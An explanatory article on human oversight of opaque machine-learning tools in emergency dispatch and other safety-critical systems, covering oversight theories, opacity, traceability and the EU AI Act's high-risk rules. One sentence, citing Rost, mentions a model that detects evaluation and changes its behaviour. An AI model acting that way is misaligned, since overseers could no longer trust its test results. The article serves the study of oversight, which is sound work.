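# Human oversight of opaque machine-learning decisions in safety-critical systems

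## What human oversight of a machine-learning decision is

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of people who monitor the system and intervene to prevent or reduce harm. The EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and public bodies elsewhere promise it when they bring AI into services that lives depend on, such as emergency call centres. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The people responsible for the results often cannot tell from a model's workings why it gave a particular output. Researchers call this opacity.

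In one well-documented case, Copenhagen's emergency medical service used software during calls to the emergency number, 112, to transcribe the conversation and a classifier to estimate from the text the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. The software recalculated that probability every second from everything said so far (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). When the probability passed a preset threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the call-taker's main screen. The call-taker, a nurse or a paramedic, could ignore the alert or act on it by immediately sending an ambulance and a physician's vehicle. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool did not explain how it arrived at its predictions.

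The classifier is a machine-learning model. Its developers ran recordings of past emergency calls through a program instead of writing rules for recognising a cardiac arrest. The program adjusted its own internal numbers until its outputs matched the known outcomes as closely as possible, and nobody can read those numbers as reasons for its decisions. The call-taker, the software and the crews together form a safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious physical damage. Blomberg and colleagues describe the call-taker's recognition of the arrest as the step that limits how soon a bystander starts resuscitation.

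Overseeing a model means watching for cases where it is wrong, judging how much harm could follow, and doing something about it. A call-taker who reads the model's alert and sends a crew is using the model, not overseeing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer from an oversight layer, and illustrates the split with a hospital tool that scores head scans for signs of bleeding. The front-line radiologist reads the scan with the tool's help and makes the diagnosis. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy. One person can hold both task and oversight roles. A front-line radiologist who notices a false finding, removes it from the report and tells the safety officer about the pattern has done some oversight during ordinary work.

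In Seattle, it is harder to say who oversees the decision. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reported that since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has prompted the fire department's call-takers to transfer some 911 callers with minor complaints to a nurse line. An assistant chief told Beekman that the call-taker keeps "the ultimate authority" over each call, but the department had no figures to share on whether the prompts left callers better or worse off. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed the research on such tools and called for evaluation in live services before routine use. Seattle began routine use before such an evaluation, and by September 2026 officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program.

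### In, on and out of the loop

These arrangements are often described using the metaphor of a loop. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default, but a person can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can step in before the output takes effect. Automatic emergency braking in a car comes close to this last arrangement because it happens too fast for the driver to correct (Baum and Laux, 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*).

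In both Copenhagen and Seattle, the call-taker is in the loop for the decision that matters to the caller, because no crew leaves and no transfer happens unless the call-taker acts. Seattle's politicians want to keep it that way. Councilmember Rob Saka said "humans must be in the loop" in KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* quotes the fire chief, who told the council committee that the software can put a message on the screen but the choice "still rests with the dispatcher".

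That answer can be true of a person who oversees nothing. Suppose a call-taker clicks "approve" on every suggested transfer without comparing the suggestion with what the caller has said. A person has handled every transfer, but the outcomes are exactly those the software would have produced alone. Baum and Laux hold that clicking does not make this person an overseer. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make the same complaint about jobs that consist of approving a predetermined computation, which add only "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. They write that in some of these systems the human is there to tick a box, and the builders never gave that person's judgement a way to affect the outcome. Even where people can affect the outcome, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can keep them from using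 their judgement.

Baum and Laux propose replacing the spatial metaphor with a causal test of whether there would be any output if the person did nothing. If there would be none, the person's part is constitutive, and the process stops until they act. If the output would appear anyway but the person could have prevented or changed it, their part is corrective. The two can look almost identical on a screen. Suppose the Copenhagen software sent an ambulance by itself unless the call-taker cancelled within ten seconds. The same person would sit in front of the same alert, but if they were absent, an ambulance would now go out, whereas before none would have. An older scale of automation levels puts a computer that acts if the human approves right next to one that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux think the scale therefore treats a difference in kind as one more increment.

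On this account, an overseer is someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor a process and who is in a position to intervene in it, so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. A good overseer changes nothing most of the time, but is still overseeing the process because they would have corrected a bad output. Oversight can also take place outside individual calls. A supervisor who reads a week's log of alerts and has the threshold changed is on the loop with a delay. So is a medical director who sets limits in advance on which calls the software may flag and revises them as results come in. Their changes affect only later calls, so they cannot rescue the caller on the line at that moment.

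The conscientious call-taker in Copenhagen is an awkward case for this test, which classes them as a gate even though they may catch errors all day. Baum and Laux reply that one person can hold both roles, but that the combination needs care because someone who has to keep the process moving has less distance from it. They suggest either an independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation or a design that shows when the operator's judgement disagrees with an independent benchmark.

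Baum and Laux also worry about how overseers form their judgements. Some people form their own view and then compare it with the machine's. Others, after long exposure to a model, come to interpret cases through it. Baum and Laux give the example of an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has been shaped by an early-warning system's predictions. The clinician can still overrule the system, but the check is weaker because oversight presupposes an assessment at least partly independent of the system. The same could happen to a call-taker who has received cardiac-arrest alerts for years.

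### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person can be in a position to influence a decision and still be unable to oversee it effectively. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and conclude that an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

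Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A call-taker lacks it if pressing "dismiss" only clears the alert from the screen and the dispatch software sends the crew anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and they also apply the term when a workplace disregards the overseer's actions by default. An unattractive option, such as halting an entire production line, is still a real one.

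Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including that a risk is imminent and which action would reduce it. This knowledge is less reliable when alerts don't give reasons. If the speech-to-text stage mishears a word and the probability jumps, the call-taker sees an alert that looks the same as a well-founded one. Sterz and colleagues do not require perfect knowledge, however, and unlike many overseers, the call-taker can ask the caller whether the patient is breathing.

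Self-control is the capacity to choose any of the available courses of action and to follow through. A call-taker who is too exhausted at the end of a night shift to read an alert lacks it. Boredom can also undermine self-control, as in the job Sterz and colleagues imagine of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. On their account, haste alone does not remove self-control, and someone who hits a stop button by reflex to save a colleague's arm has still acted as an effective overseer.

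A call-taker may have all of this and still hold back because managers judge each shift by how many ambulances stay free. That call-taker lacks fitting intentions, which require an overseer to want to reduce the risk with due regard for other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may also let a bad output stand if they fear they cannot justify the change. Seattle's fire department says it does not penalise call-takers who ignore the prompts. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates told Beekman this matters because rewards for agreeing with the AI could weaken the human's role at the end of the chain.

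According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. They therefore equate effective oversight with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a call centre has no moral grounds for blaming its call-takers after a death if it named them as overseers but gave them no working override or no way to tell a good alert from a bad one. Sterz and colleagues warn against inferring legal liability from their definition.

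They leave competence out of the four conditions because they treat it as something that helps a person meet those conditions. They also deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, since a factory robot and a university-admissions tool call for different kinds of control. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they do not say how much of it a given setting needs. A call centre can therefore use the conditions to find out what is wrong with its oversight, but not to prove that its oversight is good enough.

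### Monitoring and intervention

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate work by people to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because the work is deliberate, an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it, rather than rely on whoever happens to be in the room.

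They also place the test of success elsewhere. For Sterz and colleagues, effectiveness is a matter of what the overseer has and wants. Gaube and colleagues measure it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The two can come apart: a centre could have alert, informed and willing call-takers with a working override and still see no fewer deaths. The groups draw the boundary of the job differently as well. Sterz and colleagues do not count the monitoring of system performance as part of human oversight, whereas Gaube and colleagues include the people who watch for declining accuracy and have the model retrained. For an emergency service the wider boundary is the more useful one, since a badly set threshold is almost impossible to spot from inside a single call. (None of this is a debate among strangers. Kevin Baum is an author of all three of these works, so where they agree, the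 agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.)

The oversight process is a repeating cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. For example, the alert may appear while a caller is describing a man who fainted but is now sitting up and talking. The call-taker monitors by comparing the alert with the caller's account, then assesses risk by weighing a wasted emergency response against a missed cardiac arrest. The call-taker decides to override the alert and intervenes by sending an ordinary response instead of the full one. The cycle then repeats, because the caller may next report that the man has stopped talking.

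To monitor well, people need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and the action has to be feasible at that moment without unacceptable consequences. In Seattle, monitoring can fail for lack of information, because the city does not track how long callers wait for ambulances that the nurse line orders. The fire chief told the council committee that once a caller has moved to the nurse line, the call is "out of our system". If a prompt led a call-taker to transfer someone who needed an ambulance quickly, the city's records would not show the long wait that followed, and the call-taker, who has authority over the transfer, may never learn how it turned out.

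Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims of oversight, each more demanding than the one before:

- **Handover.** People take over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. For this they need to know what is going on at the moment of transfer. In Copenhagen it was easy, because call-takers were doing the whole job anyway: the software missed about a quarter of the calls through downtime, and they carried on without it.
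- **Error detection.** The overseer identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. Success depends on whether the errors are detectable at all, on the overseer's ability, and on what interventions are available.
- **Synergy.** The overseer corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where human and machine together do better than either would alone. Human mistakes count here too, since a person who overrides a correct alert has added a risk.

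Much of the case for keeping people alongside machines depends on the third aim, but there is little evidence that this arrangement achieves it. In the randomised trial in Copenhagen, call-takers who saw the model's alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't see them, even though the model flagged a larger share of the arrests than call-takers recognised.

### Meaningful human control

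Some safety researchers prefer the term "meaningful human control", which entered the debate on autonomous weapons around 2010 and later spread to self-driving cars. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) defines it as the ability of a system, including its people, technology and organisation, to be under human control so as to avoid accidents, within the limits of what humans can do. Johnsen and Park interpret human oversight in the EU's sense as concentrating on designing high-risk AI so that people can monitor it and intervene.

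Johnsen and Park prefer the broader concept because it covers design, daily operation and learning from accidents. They take their priorities from a standard ranking of safety measures, which puts removing a hazard first, alarms and displays further down, and procedures and training lower still. By that ranking, telling a call-taker to monitor the software is among the weaker protections. Stronger protections come from earlier decisions about whether a centre needs the tool, what the alert should look like and how many alerts one person can handle. After an accident, they want investigators to treat "human error" as the start of the inquiry and look for the design faults behind it.

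How far meaningful human control differs from oversight depends on how oversight is defined. Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, and Gaube and colleagues include organisation and design in their definition. Johnsen and Park concede that meaningful human control is useful only once someone has specified it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have tried to do so by tying control to whether a system responds to human reasons and whether its actions trace back to a person. Baum and Laux regard that work as a natural complement to their own, though their taxonomy does not depend on any theory of moral responsibility. The practical advantage of the term "control" is that it makes it easier to conclude that a system needs redesigning, or should not go into service, even when adding another person to watch it would be cheaper.

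Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight differently. They define control as operational: it happens before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and it can prevent harm only by working through control. By these definitions, the call-taker who dismisses a false alert exercises control, and the supervisor who reviews the log a month later exercises oversight. Gaube and colleagues would call both overseers. A contract that promises "human oversight" of a dispatch tool could therefore mean either person, though only the call-taker can help the caller during the call.

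## What an opaque model hides from its overseer

The researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, any of which may prevent a call-taker from finding out why a cardiac-arrest alert has appeared. The company may keep the model secret, or the people using it may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. The model may also work in a way that does not fit human reasoning, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls "cognitive mismatch". Each source needs a different remedy, and there is no easy remedy for cognitive mismatch.

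### What disclosure and training can cure

When a model is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, disclosure solves the problem. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, but judges can't see how it works because its owner treats the method as a trade secret. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that COMPAS's documentation describes a model people could interpret if the owner published it. Rost agrees in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests laws that would push decision-makers towards open-source systems, but acknowledges that companies and governments have clear interests in keeping their methods private.

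Training or an independent expert helps when overseers lack knowledge. A call centre does not need every call-taker to study statistics, but it does need someone who can read the provider's test results critically. However, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who understand how opaque models work may still be unable to examine one, because it has too many connections and weights (the internal numbers set during training).

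If the provider of the Copenhagen classifier disclosed every weight and the call centre hired an expert to study them, the expert could recompute any alert exactly and still be unable to say which feature of the call triggered it in terms a medical director could check. Neither disclosing the model nor training people to study it removes this kind of opacity. *The Tyranny of Data?* proposes using a different kind of model that people can read, though it may be less accurate.

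Rost adds a harder case, in which a model detects that someone is evaluating it and changes its behaviour. Full access to the weights and training logs does not solve that problem. This is much more of a worry with the most capable general-purpose models than with a narrow classifier of emergency calls.

A centre that buys a commercial dispatch tool can face secrecy, lack of knowledge and unreadable weights at once. Secrecy is the easiest of the three to deal with in a contract, so the centre may negotiate access to the source code and mistakenly think it has dealt with opacity.

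### How engineers trace conventional software

Engineers who write critical software by hand leave a record that others can follow. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual sequence. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, write safety requirements for them, and build the system. They then verify that it meets the specification and validate that it serves its safety purpose.

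One hazard in a hand-written dispatch program is that a cardiac arrest will wait in the queue behind minor calls. The engineers write a requirement that the program must move a call to the top of the queue within one second if the call-taker ticks both "unconscious" and "not breathing normally". A programmer implements this in a few lines of code and labels them with the requirement's number. Testers give the same number to their tests, which cover calls with both boxes ticked, calls with neither ticked, and a queue already full of urgent calls.

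A reviewer can now start from the hazard and follow its number to the code and the test results, or start from a line of code and find out why it is there. The reviewer can also work out what the program will do with a call that nobody tested. If the call-taker ticks "not breathing normally" but leaves the other box blank, the condition fails and the call stays where it is. That rule may be dangerous, but the reviewer can discover this by reading the code, before a caller is harmed. Tracing lets other people find wrong requirements, though it does not guarantee that engineers chose the right ones. Functional safety standards rely heavily on this kind of evidence.

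### Where learned weights break the chain

If the centre replaces that rule with a learned classifier, the chain breaks first at the requirement. The National Academies explain that training examples take the place of the written specification for a learned component. Recorded calls can't include every possible call, so the specification is always incomplete. For calls the examples don't cover, engineers have to assume that similar inputs should produce similar outputs.

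The next break in traceability is between the requirement and the code. A large network has millions or billions of parameters, and none is labelled with a requirement's number. An engineer cannot point to the weights that handle "not breathing", because many weights help process those words, and the same weights help process everything else the caller says.

A reviewer cannot check a finished model against its requirements by reading it. The National Academies conclude that engineers cannot find gaps and errors in a large network by inspecting its internals. Mathematical proof might replace inspection, but in 2025 the National Academies judged methods for verifying neural networks to be orders of magnitude behind the leading perception models. Many existing proofs also concern small changes to an image's pixels, which poorly represent the effects of a change in the weather.

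That leaves testing, which shows how often the model was right on a particular set of calls. A reviewer can use the result to predict what share of similar arrests the model will catch, but not whether it will catch a particular one. The accuracy rates are also low by the standards of critical software. The National Academies contrast an error rate of 5%, which is excellent on a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that engineers expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, since one rate is for errors per image and the other is for equipment failures, but the National Academies think the gap is too wide for statistical learning alone to close.

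The classifier is also harder to repair. When the hand-written program fails, engineers find the faulty line, change it and rerun the tests linked to it. When the classifier misses an arrest, they can add similar calls to the training data and retrain it, but retraining may change every weight, so they have to repeat all the tests to check whether the model has become worse at something else.

Some engineers are trying to rebuild parts of the chain from requirements to test results. In *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton (2025) worked on a component that helps a car perceive its surroundings. The National Academies want designers to list the situations a system will meet and specify how much training data each one needs and how varied that data must be. Reviewers could then trace a requirement to the data and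 then to the test results, though they still could not read the model's weights in between.

### What the overseer loses

Overseers on shift don't read code, even when it is traceable. A model's opacity affects them indirectly, because engineers can no longer tell them in advance what the system will do and when to distrust it.

An opaque model hides the reasons for its output, so its overseer can't tell whether it already accounts for something they know. Suppose a flood model gives a 30% chance that a town will flood tonight, and the duty officer has just heard that a sluice gate is jammed. Raising the estimate would count the jam twice if the model already reflects it through upstream water levels, but leaving the estimate alone would ignore the jam if it doesn't. Rudin describes the same difficulty in court. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to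 account for it themselves, and many of them may not know this.

The hidden reason may also be a bad one. The National Academies mention an image classifier that distinguished bears from dogs by relying on snow in the background. Similarly, if most of a wildfire-camera model's training pictures of smoke came from one ridge, the model might learn to recognise the ridge. A lookout who sees only "smoke, 94%" could not tell whether the model had detected smoke or the ridge.

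**The boundary of the model's competence.** A flood model built from twenty years of river readings may still produce a depth for rainfall twice as heavy as any in that record, and display it on the map in the usual colours. Even its developers may struggle to say where its competence ends. According to the National Academies, coverage is hard to define for complex data such as images, and many projects reuse data collected for another purpose. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but it will also make mistakes. Networks tend to learn only the features they need for their training task, so the detector can miss inputs that are new in other respects.

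In Copenhagen, part of the boundary was easier to see. The software used a Danish language model, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* lists dialects, accents and callers who did not speak Danish among its limitations. A call-taker can hear an accent and give less weight to the absence of an alert, but the flood officer has no such cue.

An opaque model hides whether a surprising output is correct or an error. A model adds most when it is right and the person would have been wrong. In Copenhagen, an alert during what sounded like a simple faint might signal a cardiac arrest the call-taker would have missed, or it might be a false alarm. The alert looks the same in both cases.

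Outside evidence sometimes reveals an opaque model's error. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used predictions from the company BreezoMeter that described dangerously polluted air as "good – ideal air quality for outdoor activities". People were reporting ash on their cars, and other models showed that the air was hazardous, so anyone who checked could tell that the prediction was wrong. Rudin, who recounts the case, thinks outsiders will never learn what went wrong inside the model. A forecast of where a fire will be tomorrow is harder to check, because nobody can observe the outcome yet.

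**Warning that conditions have drifted.** Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in service. The National Academies describe three ways it can arise:

- The training data leave out part of the conditions in which the system has to work. A wildfire model might have no examples from a particular kind of forest.
- Engineers train the model on simulations because real cases are rare or dangerous to record. A model of dam failures would probably need such data, and a real failure may not behave like the simulated ones.
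- Rare cases become common. Training usually reduces the average error, which can mean accepting more mistakes on unusual cases. In a heatwave or an epidemic, a dispatch model's unusual calls may become its ordinary ones just when the centre is busiest.

A confidence score offers limited protection. Engineers can calibrate a model so that about 99% of the predictions it makes with 99% confidence are correct. But they calibrate it for the conditions they expect, so if those conditions change, the displayed confidence can stay at 99% while accuracy falls.

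Readable models also drift. A simple formula for predicting a river's level from rainfall will go wrong after developers pave over the floodplain. But a hydrologist who can read the formula will see that it assumes the ground absorbs water, and can stop using it before the next storm. With an opaque model, people may have to wait for the errors to show up. The National Academies therefore call for continuous assessment of systems after they enter service.

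### Whether opacity rules out responsible use

Rudin thinks developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. By "interpretable" she means that the developer restricts the model's form so that people in the field can follow it, for example by using a short list of rules. Her objection to adding a second model that explains the first is partly logical. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it doesn't match, it will sometimes be wrong about what the original does, and the overseer won't know when. (Whether explanations help people catch errors in practice is a separate, experimental question.)

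Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules using age, sex and previous offences performed about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms it compared on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more from being able to interpret the results, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated.

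Rudin proposes forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, would require the deployer to show that no interpretable model reaches similar accuracy. It predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. Rudin also offers a milder rule, requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

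The best reply to Rudin is that her evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or a cable's repair history, whereas emergency calls are sound and wildfire cameras produce pixels. She argues that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. If the best readable classifier of emergency calls missed more cardiac arrests than an opaque one, her original rule would still allow the opaque one, but the strict burden of proof could lead to deaths. Her milder rule looks the most useful for emergency services, because a centre could then see what it would give up by choosing the readable model.

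The philosopher Alex John London defends using opaque models when testing shows that they are reliable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer spreads, until trials showed the theory was wrong. London adds that experienced clinicians often cannot fully explain their own judgements. He concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that a general preference for simpler models would lead to more patient deaths wherever those models are less accurate.

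*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends the preference for interpretable systems over more accurate opaque ones against the charge that it is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may share this preference, and that a model helps nobody if the people it advises ignore it. The Copenhagen trial, where the alerts made no significant difference, lends this some support. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* suggests that call-takers may have hesitated because the alerts came without reasons, but it also mentions poor training and the number of false alerts. No study has established which of these mattered.

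London's argument faces a stronger objection when applied to disasters. A drug trial is informative because future patients will mostly resemble the people in the trial. The flood that matters most may be unlike any on record, and nobody can run a trial on a hundred floods of that size. The National Academies similarly note that the validity of detectors for unfamiliar conditions depends on assumptions that engineers cannot check before deployment. London's argument is therefore more convincing for cardiac-arrest calls, which a large centre receives often enough to measure a model's performance, than for a once-in-a-century flood.

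The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the particular decision, not on the use of AI. Denying someone an ambulance requires an explanation, but a camera alert that prompts a lookout to check a hillside does not. Robbins doubts that an AI system should be asked to supply the explanation, because it is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and those people could write the rules themselves and use ordinary software. On this view, services should not use opaque models for decisions that require reasons. In later work, Robbins also argued for confining such models within an "envelope" of known inputs, outputs and boundaries. For instance, a nurse-line tool might handle only adults whose complaints are on a fixed list that excludes chest pain.

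People can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. Hardly anyone could write a program that distinguishes bears from dogs in photographs, but anyone who learned that a classifier was relying on snow to do so would know something was wrong. An explanation can therefore expose a fault in a model even when nobody could replace the model with hand-written rules.

Confinement is the more practical half of Robbins's proposal, but it depends on detecting when a case falls outside the limits. Ordinary software can enforce a limit on age or type of complaint, and reviewers can trace that software's logic. A limit such as "only in weather like the training data" may require another learned model, which can also fail without warning.

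## What the EU AI Act covers and requires

Opacity is one of the European Union's reasons for regulating AI. The European Commission explains in *AI Act*, its online overview of the law, that older legislation did not deal with opacity well enough. The law lists uses that make a system high-risk and attaches duties to them, including human oversight, but it does not ban models for being opaque.

Most of those duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For a tool like Copenhagen's, the software company would be the provider and the ambulance service the deployer.

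An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law regulates and that needs an independent assessment, as many medical devices do. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. The two entries most relevant to emergencies are point 5(d), which covers emergency calls, dispatch and triage, and point 2, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure.

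Both entries are short, so a lot depends on how officials interpret them. The European Commission should have issued guidelines by 2 February 2026, but in May it released only a draft, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and it left the compliance duties for separate guidance (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission aims to publish a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. None seems to have appeared by early December, so the Commission's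 examples may still change.

### Emergency calls, dispatch and forecasts

Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services, sets priorities for dispatch, or triages emergency patients. The European Commission suggests that "emergency calls" can include text messages and video. Its examples show where it would draw the line:

| Tool | Draft classification | The Commission's reason |
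|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks 112 calls by urgency and routes responders | High-risk | It classifies calls and sets priorities for dispatch |
| Live assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | It helps the call-taker classify the call |
| Transcription of poor-quality calls, including keywords | Outside 5(d) | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
| Wildfire tool that triggers dispatch or recommends how to allocate staff | High-risk | It has a decisive role in sending resources |
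| General modelling of floods or wildfire spread | Outside 5(d) | It has no link to dispatch |
| Weather-risk intelligence for positioning crews in advance | Within 5(d), but exempt | Its task is preparatory, and analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the priorities |

The live assistant closely resembles the Copenhagen software and is high-risk even though a call-taker makes every decision. Seattle's prompts would probably also be high-risk if a European city used them, because the software has to evaluate a call before it can suggest the nurse line.

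Transcription and classification are less distinct than the table suggests, because the transcription tool also picks out keywords. A program that highlights "chest pain" but not "dizzy" has sorted the caller's words by importance. The Commission evidently thinks this is different from inferring that the caller may be having a heart attack. That distinction works for a standalone tool, since the call-taker can still hear the caller. But if the transcript feeds a classifier, the Commission treats the two as one system, so a company cannot avoid the high-risk duties by selling them as separate modules.

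Forecasting tools fall under point 5(d) of Annex III only if their specific purpose is to decide when or where to send emergency services. The oversight rules therefore do not cover a model that predicts flood depth, although a duty officer may rely on it when deciding whether to evacuate a town. This exclusion follows from the wording of point 5(d), which concerns calls, dispatch and triage, and not from any finding that forecasting errors are harmless. An agency that wants a proper means of overseeing its flood model will have to require one in the contract.

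Under Article 25, an organisation also takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A fire service could take on these duties if it bought a general fire-spread model and began using it to decide where to send engines. The original provider must then help, for example by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

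### An exemption that depends on a human check

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose purpose appears in Annex III. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, and must document its reasoning and register the system. Authorities can ask to see the documentation.

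The Commission's draft starts from the principle that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose appears in Annex III. A dispatch tool is still for dispatch if someone checks its output, so a provider cannot make it low-risk just by requiring a human check. Yet the Commission exempts the weather-risk tool partly because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities, which seems inconsistent with that principle.

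The draft offers a way to reconcile the two by treating human involvement as evidence of what kind of task the system performs. Without the analysts and the commander, no later assessment would follow the weather-risk tool's output, and its priorities would become the decision. Their presence therefore helps show that the tool comes early in the process. The wildfire tool that recommends staff allocations also supports people who make the final decision, but it is high-risk with or without them because it has already done the assessment.

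This works in principle, but the boundary is hard to apply. According to the Commission, general information can be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot. "Fire danger is high across the region tonight" is general, and "station two engines in the northern valley" is a recommendation. But a tool that helps position crews is likely to produce something in between. If it ranks ten valleys by risk and the commander has three crews, the top of the ranking is close to a deployment plan. When discussing narrow procedural tasks, the Commission refuses to exempt systems that score or rank data for a decision, and it would make sense to apply the same caution here.

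A bigger problem is that Article 14 does not apply to exempt systems. The exemption relies on people checking the output, but it also removes the provider's duty to design the tool so that they can check it well. If the commander approved every ranking without reading it, the tool would probably stay exempt, because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. The Commission could fix this in the final guidelines by asking providers who rely on human confirmation to show that the people confirming have the information and time to disagree.

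### Critical infrastructure

Point 2 covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Commission adds that a member state must have formally identified the operator as a critical entity. The same pressure-monitoring model could therefore be high-risk at one water company but fall outside point 2 at another.

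Under the draft guidelines, a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. Examples include software that adjusts traffic lights to traffic conditions, models that detect heavy vehicles on a weak bridge, and models that predict sewage overflows that would affect drinking water. A model that forecasts electricity demand does not qualify, because other equipment handles the grid's core safety functions.

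The Commission treats maintenance less consistently. Its general test includes AI that detects worn parts if neglecting them could directly lead to injury, but its examples for roads and gas pipelines exclude predictive maintenance. In those examples, the Commission is probably assuming that other safeguards will still work if the model fails. It tells assessors to consider whether a backup exists, so an operator that later removes the backup may make the model high-risk without changing the model itself.

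The EU also amended the Act in July 2026, after the draft guidelines came out. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarifies what a safety component is. It excludes systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation in respects unrelated to safety, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its provider calls it. The draft guidelines treat a system as a safety component only if it performs one of six listed protective functions. The final version will need to cover systems that perform none of these functions but can still hurt people when they fail.

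Point 2 leaves out AI safety components in nuclear energy production, since separate treaties and laws cover nuclear safety.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The July amendment changed dozens of provisions but not Articles 13, 14 or 26. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's full text.

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider who sells an alert that call-takers cannot dismiss has breached this duty, even if the alert has never been used.

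Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse, for example if a call-taker treats the absence of a cardiac-arrest alert as proof that the patient is fine. The paragraph gives particular weight to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so oversight supplements those requirements and does not excuse a poor model.

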